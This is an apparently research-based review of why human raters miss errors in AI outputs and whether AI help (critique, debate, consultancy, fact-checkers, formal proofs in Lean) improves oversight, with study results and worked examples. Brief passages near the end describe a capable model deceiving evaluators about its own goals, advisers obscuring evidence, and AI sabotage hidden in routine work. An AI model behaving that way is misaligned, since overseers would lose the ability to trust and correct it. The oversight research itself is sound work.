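A second reading finds many errors that the first one missed, even when the same person does both. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025), in *MQM Re-Annotation*, asked professional translators to mark errors in machine translations. Later they showed each translator a text already marked by that translator or a colleague, without saying which, and asked them to correct the marks and add any that were missing.

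| Changes per 100 existing marks | New errors added | Old marks deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Own work, Chinese–English | 30 | 11 |
| Own work, English–German | 41 | 10 |
| A colleague's work, Chinese–English | 59 | 25 |
| A colleague's work, English–German | 55 | 21 |

The translators who reread their own marks presumably knew the languages no better the second time, so knowledge gaps can't explain most of what they had missed. They had probably overlooked these errors or not compared every phrase with the original. Some of the errors they added may have been false alarms, but rereading also made separate groups of translators agree more often. Before rereading, they agreed on which of two translations was better 53% of the time for Chinese–English and 57% for English–German. Agreement rose to 57% and 66% when one group reread its own marks and the other reread a colleague's.

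A second reader may also trust the first too much. Riley and colleagues added false marks to some texts, and translators left 13% of the false marks unchanged for Chinese–English and 25% for English–German. One translator kept 79%, while most kept far fewer. A company could find readers who trust earlier marks too much by planting false marks as well as real errors.

Having two raters read every response is expensive, so a company might ask raters how confident they are and send only the responses they are unsure about to a second rater. The Moses experiments suggest that this will help only a little with knowledge neglect, because people who fell for the illusion were less confident than usual but still fairly sure.

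Suppose 100 out of 1,000 responses contain an error that the first rater missed. The rater expresses doubt about 30 of these and about 90 of the other 900, so a second rater reads 120 responses. If the second rater catches half of the errors in them, the company finds 15 of the 100. Sending 120 responses at random would find about 6. Using confidence is better than choosing at random, but 85 errors remain. (These numbers are invented.)

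A rater's confidence should be a better guide to skipped checks and to knowledge gaps the rater knows about. A rater who hasn't looked up the weight of the Moon rocks is aware of that, and could say so if the form had a "not checked" box. Without one, a guess looks the same as a verified answer.

Disagreement between raters may also signal an error. When four out of five raters prefer the Houston response, the fifth may be careless or may be the only one who noticed the mistake. Having someone review the response alongside the fifth rater's explanation would take little extra work and might keep the most useful of the five ratings from being outvoted.

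### Experts, time and sources

Assigning responses to raters who know the subject is the obvious way to address knowledge gaps. It should also reduce knowledge neglect, although the graduate students in Cantor and Marsh's study still missed errors in their own fields.

The choice of people can matter more than the instructions. Kocmi and colleagues hired professionals experienced in detailed error classification to repeat the thorough annotation on the same translations. The new annotators marked 0.53 errors per passage, while the original experts had marked 3.37. The researchers attributed the gap mainly to the change of annotators. Experience with a method therefore doesn't guarantee thorough work, though the new group may have had a higher threshold for calling something an error as well as a lower detection rate.

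Experts are also scarce and costly. Kocmi and colleagues estimate that trained annotators can cost twice as much as translators or bilingual speakers, and that full error classification can cost up to about ten times as much per passage as a simple score. It might make sense to send experts only the technical claims and leave the rest to other raters.

More time and better sources mostly help with errors that raters miss because they skip checks. In *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024) found that annotators working without help took 71 seconds for each error they marked and spent much of their time scanning for possible errors. At that pace, a rater with three minutes would mark two or three errors at most. Kasner and colleagues' crowdworkers took a little over two minutes to check a text of about 120 words against its data, which cost about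 $500 per 1,000 texts.

Giving raters time and sources doesn't guarantee that they will use them. OpenAI's contractors spent 50 minutes on a code review and still missed many bugs, and the DeFacto annotators missed inconsistencies although they had the source text. It would probably help to have raters include their checks in their answers, for example by copying the sentence that supports each important claim. Nobody seems to have tested how many more errors raters would catch this way, but their answers would at least show which claims they had checked.

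### Replacing judgement with a check

A computer can check some claims, which avoids all three reasons that raters miss errors, at least for whatever the check covers. The usual example is a unit test, which runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the result with the right one. Fatigue and skimming don't affect a test, but it covers only the cases someone thought to include. When Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing two easy tests, training produced programs that could pass easy tests, but not necessarily harder ones. People still have to decide what the program should do and which unusual inputs matter.

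Looking up sources can be only partly automated. Software can check whether a cited article exists, and this check is increasingly worth running. An audit of nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers, described on the news page that carries Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*, found that about one in 277 papers from the first weeks of 2026 cited a paper that didn't exist, up from one in 2,828 in 2023. The same page reports that three editors of an education journal published an editorial with 31 references, at least nine of them wrong or invented. Checking that references exist would catch many of these errors, but it wouldn't show whether a real article supports the claim or is right.

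The most thorough option is formal proof. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a proof compiles only if every step follows from the definitions and results already proved. Lean therefore rejects any step that depends on a wrong sign, which a reader might miss.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts about 372 mathematical problems, all written by an unreleased model. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, with changes ranging from repaired proofs to a corrected citation.

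An embedded error can be as small as a wrong sign, and everything around it can look right. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that none of the three withdrawn manuscripts came with Lean code. About 45% of the full set did. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promises to add more formal proofs as they become available.

Lean checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement at the top of the code, but not whether that statement is the one the paper claims to prove. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed this match for OpenAI's results. In November, Xena reported that about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One manuscript presents a proof of a conjecture in algebra that had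 been open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. A reader who sees "checked in Lean" might assume that the check covers the whole result.

Even a short formal statement can mislead a reader much as the Moses question does. Xena gives two lines of Lean code that look like Fermat's Last Theorem but are false. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The code makes this claim about Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A mathematician who knows Lean well enough to recognise the problem on a careful reading could easily miss it when reading for the gist.

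In this case Lean would still provide some protection, because nobody could prove a false statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous. If the code also required `a` to be less than zero, no natural number would qualify, and the "theorem" would be trivially true. Lean would accept the proof, and only a person who compared the statement with the original would notice the mistake.

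That comparison can be a lot of work. The AI company Axiom produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the proof's final statement means. Xena's post says its author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, since an error in them would probably have made the theorem false.

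Checking can take a lot of computing power too. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 13 million lines, and the post's author could compile it only after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. Checking ordinary papers has become much easier. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can follow to verify their own results. An AI usually writes the code, but the mathematician doesn't have to trust the AI's judgement about the proof, because Lean checks each step.

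People also have to judge whether a correct result is interesting, whether earlier work is credited and whether the explanation is clear. OpenAI has said it wants to improve the citations and exposition in future releases. A rater comparing two verified proofs could focus on these qualities without the risk of choosing a clearer proof that contains a false step.

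## Does help from AI let evaluators catch what they would miss?

Most chatbot responses contain claims that no program can check, so someone still has to judge them. Help from AI lets people catch some errors they would otherwise miss, but it also leads them to accept mistakes they would have avoided alone. In several experiments, people with help did no better than if they had simply believed the AI.

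In principle, help should work well. Suppose an assistant reads the Apollo response first and comments that the rocket left from Florida, not Houston. The rater then only has to check the launch site, rather than search two hundred words for an error. Such a comment should be a good remedy for knowledge neglect, and a link to a source would make the rater less likely to skip the check. A knowledge gap is harder to fix. If the assistant comments that the lunar module slowed down, not sped up, a rater who doesn't know orbital mechanics may have no way to choose between the two claims except to trust the assistant.

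The assistant's comments are also fluent text that may contain errors. The assistant might wrongly claim that Apollo 11 launched on 17 July, and a rater who believed this would mark down a correct response. It might not mention Houston, which the rater could take as a sign that the response is fine. *Over-reliance* means accepting an assistant's judgement when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting it when it is right. Over-reliance could be especially harmful in preference data, because raters who use the same assistant will tend to make the same mistakes.

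### Critique, debate and delegation

In *critique*, a model reads a response and lists possible faults, ideally pointing to each passage and explaining what is wrong with it. The person checks each comment, discards the false ones, adds anything the model missed and then rates the response. OpenAI's CriticGPT worked this way. Earlier research cited in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that larger models write responses that are harder to critique, but are also better critics.

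*Debate*, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, has two copies of a model argue for opposite answers before a less informed judge. The hope is that the debater with the true answer can point to the exact weakness in the other's argument. Debate only works if true arguments are generally more persuasive than false ones. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had both debaters write at the same time, read each other's arguments and then reply, for three turns of up to 100 words each. The judge then picked an answer.

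Researchers usually compare debate with *consultancy*, where a single AI adviser argues for one answer. In most of these experiments, the adviser has to defend the wrong answer half the time. In *open consultancy*, the adviser defends the answer it would choose itself, which is closer to how people use a chatbot.

*Subtask delegation* breaks a question into smaller ones. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested a version in which a model splits the question, answers each part and gives its confidence from 0 to 1. People answer the parts where the model's confidence is below 0.8 and may overrule it on the others. The model then combines the answers into one. On average, a question had about nine parts, and the model passed a fifth of them to people.

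### Can people beat simple deference?

Someone who always accepts the AI's answer will be right as often as the AI. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested whether people who know an AI is usually right can do better.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions on medicine, contract law, evidence law and the invented language Lojban. They made a first guess, chatted with GPT-3.5 and then revised their answer. The researchers chose each person's four questions so that GPT-3.5 had answered exactly three correctly when asked directly beforehand. Half the participants also read an AI-written argument for each of the two answers before the chat.

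People got 55% of the questions right on their own and 71% after the chat, which was still significantly below the model's 75%. Those who had read both arguments got 73%, compared with 69% for the others. The arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall, but in an unplanned analysis they helped on the questions the model got wrong.

Each participant had one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 answered it correctly. If they had deferred to the model, none of them would have. But participants also gave wrong answers to about 100 of the questions that the model had got right, so they lost more by doubting it than they gained.

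Participants' judgement contributed little to some of the 72 successes. In 20 cases, GPT-3.5's replies during the chat supported the right answer, although it had chosen the wrong one beforehand. In 40 others, people got contradictory replies from the model, worked out the answer from its replies, or both. The instructions had suggested resetting the chat and asking again to expose contradictions. This method wouldn't reveal a mistake that a model makes consistently.

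The second study gave people more time and let them use the web. It hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions from similar fields. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes looking for evidence online. They knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Half of them also received a GPT-4-written list of points to research, such as the meaning of a particular Lojban word.

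| Who answered | Questions right |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 75% |
| People with GPT-4's answer and the web | 74% |
| People with GPT-4's answer, its research suggestions and the web | 73% |
| Ten people with only the web | 73% |

After about 16 hours of research each, people did no better than if they had accepted every answer. The research also made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. This happened even among later recruits, who could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

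Recchia and colleagues suspect confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. People may have found support for some of GPT-4's claims and so become surer of its conclusion. This bias seems likely to make embedded errors harder to catch. A rater who looks up the launch date and the names of the Apollo crew will find both correct, and may then trust the whole response more without having checked the claim about Houston.

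The ten people without AI got about the same average score, but their results varied far more. Two of them got 88% and 90% right, higher than anyone who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored below 60%. The group is too small to conclude much from, but we would expect this pattern if seeing an answer first pulls people towards it.

The research suggestions may have failed because many were poor. Experts thought only about 40% of them were likely to help a non-expert. Among the first recruits, people who received the suggestions did slightly worse than those who didn't (72% against 74%). This difference disappeared among the later recruits, after the researchers changed the pay and instructions.

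### A more hopeful earlier result

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported that people chatting with a model did better on exam-style factual questions and questions about long passages than either the people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations to see why.

On the factual questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. The number of messages made no clear difference on the reading task. Hard questions probably led to longer conversations, so the pattern on factual questions doesn't show that questioning the model did harm. But it suggests that people may have answered the factual questions they knew and otherwise trusted the model, without becoming good at spotting its mistakes.

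That strategy can work well. As a made-up example, suppose a model gets 70% of questions right and a person knows the answers to 40%. If the model is equally likely to be right whether or not the person knows the answer, the pair will get 40% + 0.6 × 70% = 82% right. If the model correctly answers every question the person can, the pair will get only 70%. The benefit therefore shrinks as models learn more, and current models can answer far more questions than those of 2022.

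### Showing evidence instead of verdicts

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) got better results when people judged only the cases where an AI was unsure. They asked raters whether each of 1,918 sentences from responses by Google's Gemini model was accurate.

They also built an AI fact-checker. It splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and used the most common verdict. They measured the AI's confidence as the share of valid runs that gave this verdict.

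The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences, while a majority vote of raters was right about 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time and the raters 71.3%. Using the raters' verdicts for those 280 sentences and the AI's for the rest gave an accuracy of 89.3%.

The researchers then tested what to show raters on the difficult sentences, with a separate group for each version. The table compares individual raters who saw some of the AI's work with raters who had no help.

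| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | More accurate (79.3% against 71.3%) | No clear change (64.0% against 61.5%) |
| Overall verdict only | More accurate | No significant change |
| Overall verdict and confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
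| Quotations, reasoning and verdicts | More accurate (86%) | Less accurate |
| Two opposing cases, as in a short debate | No clear change | No clear change |

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did best when the AI was right, but they also over-relied on it the most when it was wrong. Only the search results with quotations significantly improved accuracy overall, from 69.3% to 73.3%. The quotations probably saved raters much of the searching while leaving them to reach their own conclusions. The debate version had twice as much text as any other, and Jain and colleagues suspect raters may have ignored it.

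When several raters with the quotations voted on each difficult sentence, they got 84.5% right, and accuracy across all 1,918 sentences rose to 91.3%. Practice may explain some of this gain, because people from earlier rounds could take part again. In a later round, individual raters without help judged 82.7% of all sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first round. By then the quotations no longer made raters more accurate, and seeing the AI's full output with its confidence made them less accurate.

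The figures also imply that the AI was wrong about roughly 125 of the 1,638 sentences on which it was more confident. These errors make up about three-quarters of the mistakes left in the best version, and no rater reviewed them. Sending people only the cases the AI doubts therefore cannot catch an embedded error that the AI confidently misses.

### Results on other tasks

Xu and colleagues tested whether this approach works more widely, using 1,886 questions from nine datasets on subjects from graduate-level science to detecting deception. On the questions used for the main test, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and a majority vote of non-experts was right 49.9%. Letting people decide some of the questions on which the AI was unsure raised accuracy to only 69.3%, and the study was far too small to tell whether that gain was real.

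Choosing between the AI's answers and people's could have gained little, because the AI was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of questions. Even someone who always knew which to believe would have reached only about 78% accuracy. The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to which questions it got wrong and people got right. In the deception datasets, it was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

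The researchers then tried two kinds of help on the questions where the AI was least confident. In the first, people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. Their accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the AI's 37.7%. It rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had answered correctly and by 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, though the 5.3-point gain was not statistically significant.

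Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance. It wasn't over-reliance by Jain and colleagues' stricter measure, because when the AI was wrong, people did no worse than they did without help. But they don't seem to have made much use of the chance a second answer gave them to correct the AI. They tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right.

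Subtask delegation improved accuracy by 25 points on questions about long passages, 18 on a set of very hard academic questions and 10 on questions that required web searches, but lowered it by 41.7 points on graduate-level science questions. Each figure comes from a small number of questions, so the exact sizes are unreliable.

Delegation did not help with the deception datasets because the model split conversations into questions about their subject matter. When a conversation was about gardening, for example, the questions covered the gardening advice but not whether the AI in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. People can answer every subtask correctly and still miss a problem that none of the subtasks cover.

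### Debate with human judges

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues reported experiments with 507 people on scientific and technological subjects that few of them knew well. One subject was supersonic aircraft, which some participants wrongly believed had never existed. Participants chose between two statements, then chose again after either reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioning a single adviser. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% for those who read a debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% for those who questioned an adviser.

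This is encouraging, but the comparison favors debate. The judges in the debate group began below 50%, so random guessing would have improved their score by almost nine points. The adviser group could not have gained as much that way. With only two options, 57.6% is also not far above chance. Combining several people's votes, with some weighted more than others, did better and raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

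AI judges didn't benefit as reliably. In one set-up, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading the debates, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%. That drop was not quite statistically significant.

Earlier experiments also had mixed results. Carro and colleagues' review describes short debates that did not help people answer questions about long passages. Debate did beat a single adviser when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that it also worked better than an adviser on disputed factual claims, with human judges right 70.1% of the time. One reason may be that an adviser can obscure relevant evidence, which caused many of the judges' mistakes in one earlier study, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026).

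An adviser who defends the wrong answer half the time is fairly easy to beat, since anyone who trusts that adviser will be right only half the time. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method had helped human judges beat open consultancy, where the adviser chooses which answer to defend, with a modern leading model. Carro and colleagues also assigned their adviser's answers, so their study isn't such a test.

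Debate also needs a disagreement to start from. A judge can hardly overlook the launch site when two debaters argue about whether rockets to the Moon left from Houston or Florida, but when they argue about which Apollo response is better, the judge will notice the error only if one of them brings it up.

### Proposing errors and confirming them

In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) treat finding a possible error and checking it as separate jobs. They tested the same AI model on judging whole mathematical solutions and on judging specific suggested errors. It scored 0.68 on whole solutions and 0.90 on suggested errors, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 is perfect.

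Their system, OSVerify, splits a solution in two and then splits the halves again. A model looks for possible errors in the whole solution and in each part, always with the full solution in view. Another stage checks each suggestion 16 times and decides each time whether the error is serious, minor or not real. The solution's score is

score = the highest share of "serious" verdicts that any one suggestion received.

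The system rejects solutions with a high score and passes the rest to human experts. Nie and colleagues are mainly concerned about throwing away good solutions, since valid solutions to hard problems are rare. They therefore compare systems at the same low false alarm rate, such as 5%. If p is the share of solutions that are valid, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then

solutions to review per valid one found = 1 + (1 − p)(1 − d) / (p(1 − f)).

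On research-level problems, repeated voting on whole solutions caught 35.9% of the faulty ones, while OSVerify caught 58.0%. If one solution in ten were valid, experts would read about five solutions to find each valid one with OSVerify, compared with about seven with voting. Averaged over three sets of problems, OSVerify left 46% fewer faulty solutions for people to review, and 57% fewer after the researchers trained the checking stage. These figures may be somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the cut-off scores using the same solutions they tested the system on.

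With stronger models, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints it reviewed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, though the main results held after corrections. OSVerify also found an error in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture that human reviewers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed.

AI both suggested errors and checked them in these experiments, so the results don't directly show that people find suggested errors easier to judge. That seems likely, because OpenAI's raters agreed more about critiques when they could see a description of the known bug. But if the first stage never suggests the Houston error, the second can't confirm it, and a rater who sees that the response has passed may read it less carefully.

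A correct overall verdict doesn't prove that a judge found the error either. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) contains five sets of long solutions, which experts checked for faulty reasoning, describing any errors they found. The solutions cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming and several specialist subjects, including law and Lojban. The researchers tested separately whether models could tell that a solution was flawed and whether they could name the flaw. On the science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as some other models at the first task but clearly worse at the second.

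In one programming test, AI models and human experts tried to explain what was wrong with flawed arguments about whether a piece of code was correct. The best model succeeded 77% of the time and the experts 60%. When the argument reached the right verdict for the wrong reasons, the model's rate fell to 40% and the experts' to 26%. The experts often disagreed about these cases, so some of the low scores may reflect ambiguity. Still, both AI systems and people seem more likely to miss faulty reasoning when the conclusion is correct, much as raters miss an error embedded in a good response.

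### Do AI judges miss the same errors as people?

An AI assistant helps most when it notices what people miss. This sometimes happens, as when language models suggested many of the inconsistencies that DeFacto's annotators had overlooked. But Xu and colleagues' figures suggest that people and AI often struggle with the same questions. People were right on about 60% of the questions that the AI got right, but only about 29% of those it got wrong. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the two percentages would have been about the same.

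People and the AI did make some different kinds of mistakes. In one deception dataset, people were better at noticing social manipulation, while the AI was better at noticing technical threats. In another, people recognised familiar signs of fraud, and the AI caught sabotage hidden in routine operations. Combining people and AI may therefore help more than it did for Xu and colleagues, if someone finds a better way to decide whether to trust the person or the AI.

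Using a second AI is another option. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 pieces of work (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. One review by the same Claude model in a new session found 56 of the 150 errors, and one by GPT-5.4 found 64. Together, these two reviews found 85, while two Claude reviews found 64. But two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair, so some of the benefit may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer.

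Claude and GPT-5.4 missed the same 65 errors. If their misses had been independent, they would both have missed about 54 and together found about 96. Some of the overlap may be because certain errors were hard for any reviewer. Song used a program to match comments to planted errors and did not check the results by hand, so the exact counts are uncertain.

Better models may be more likely to miss the same errors. A study of over 350 models by Kim and colleagues, cited by Song, found that larger, more accurate models made more similar mistakes. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Asking three leading models to check a response may therefore provide much less protection than asking three independent reviewers.

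None of these studies tested whether AI judges miss the same kinds of substitution that people do, such as Moses for Noah. Researchers could give human raters and AI judges the same responses, with close and distant substitutes, then test both on the relevant facts. The results would matter for feedback training because an AI judge can make up for knowledge neglect in human raters only if it catches the errors they miss.

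### When the system knows more than its evaluator

AI helps people most when they can settle the remaining question themselves, as when a quotation shows that a date is wrong. As AI systems take on harder work, people will be able to settle fewer questions this way. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that Engels and colleagues tested oversight in four kinds of game and found that it succeeded less often as the system being overseen grew stronger. For a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system, debate succeeded most often, but its success rate also fell as the system grew stronger.

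*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* distinguishes how often a check would pass a false claim even if the person did it properly from how often the person does it wrongly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first rate is 10%, the second is 20%, and a badly done check always passes the claim. A false claim then survives one check 28% of the time and three independent checks about 2% of the time. But if the person overlooks the same detail every time, further checks add much less. A more capable system may also write false claims that pass more of the checks.

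Evaluators' expectations could make this worse. Recchia and colleagues point out that someone who knows or can guess what a capable system would answer may lean towards that answer before any critique or debate begins. In their example, a person judging whether a powerful model is telling the truth about its own goals may believe it partly because it has been right about so much else. Looking for contradictions, which helped some people against GPT-3.5, would probably fail against a model that could deceive people consistently.

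It will also become harder to tell whether AI help works. Jain and colleagues expect that researchers will struggle to get reliable correct answers as AI systems approach or overtake the experts who supply those answers. Planted errors can partly make up for this, but only if they are realistic enough.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of oversight when a system is nearly always right. If the system is right 99% of the time, an evaluator who always agrees with it will be 99% accurate without catching any errors. Researchers testing AI assistance should therefore report how well evaluators do on the cases where the AI is wrong, and include enough of those cases to measure it.
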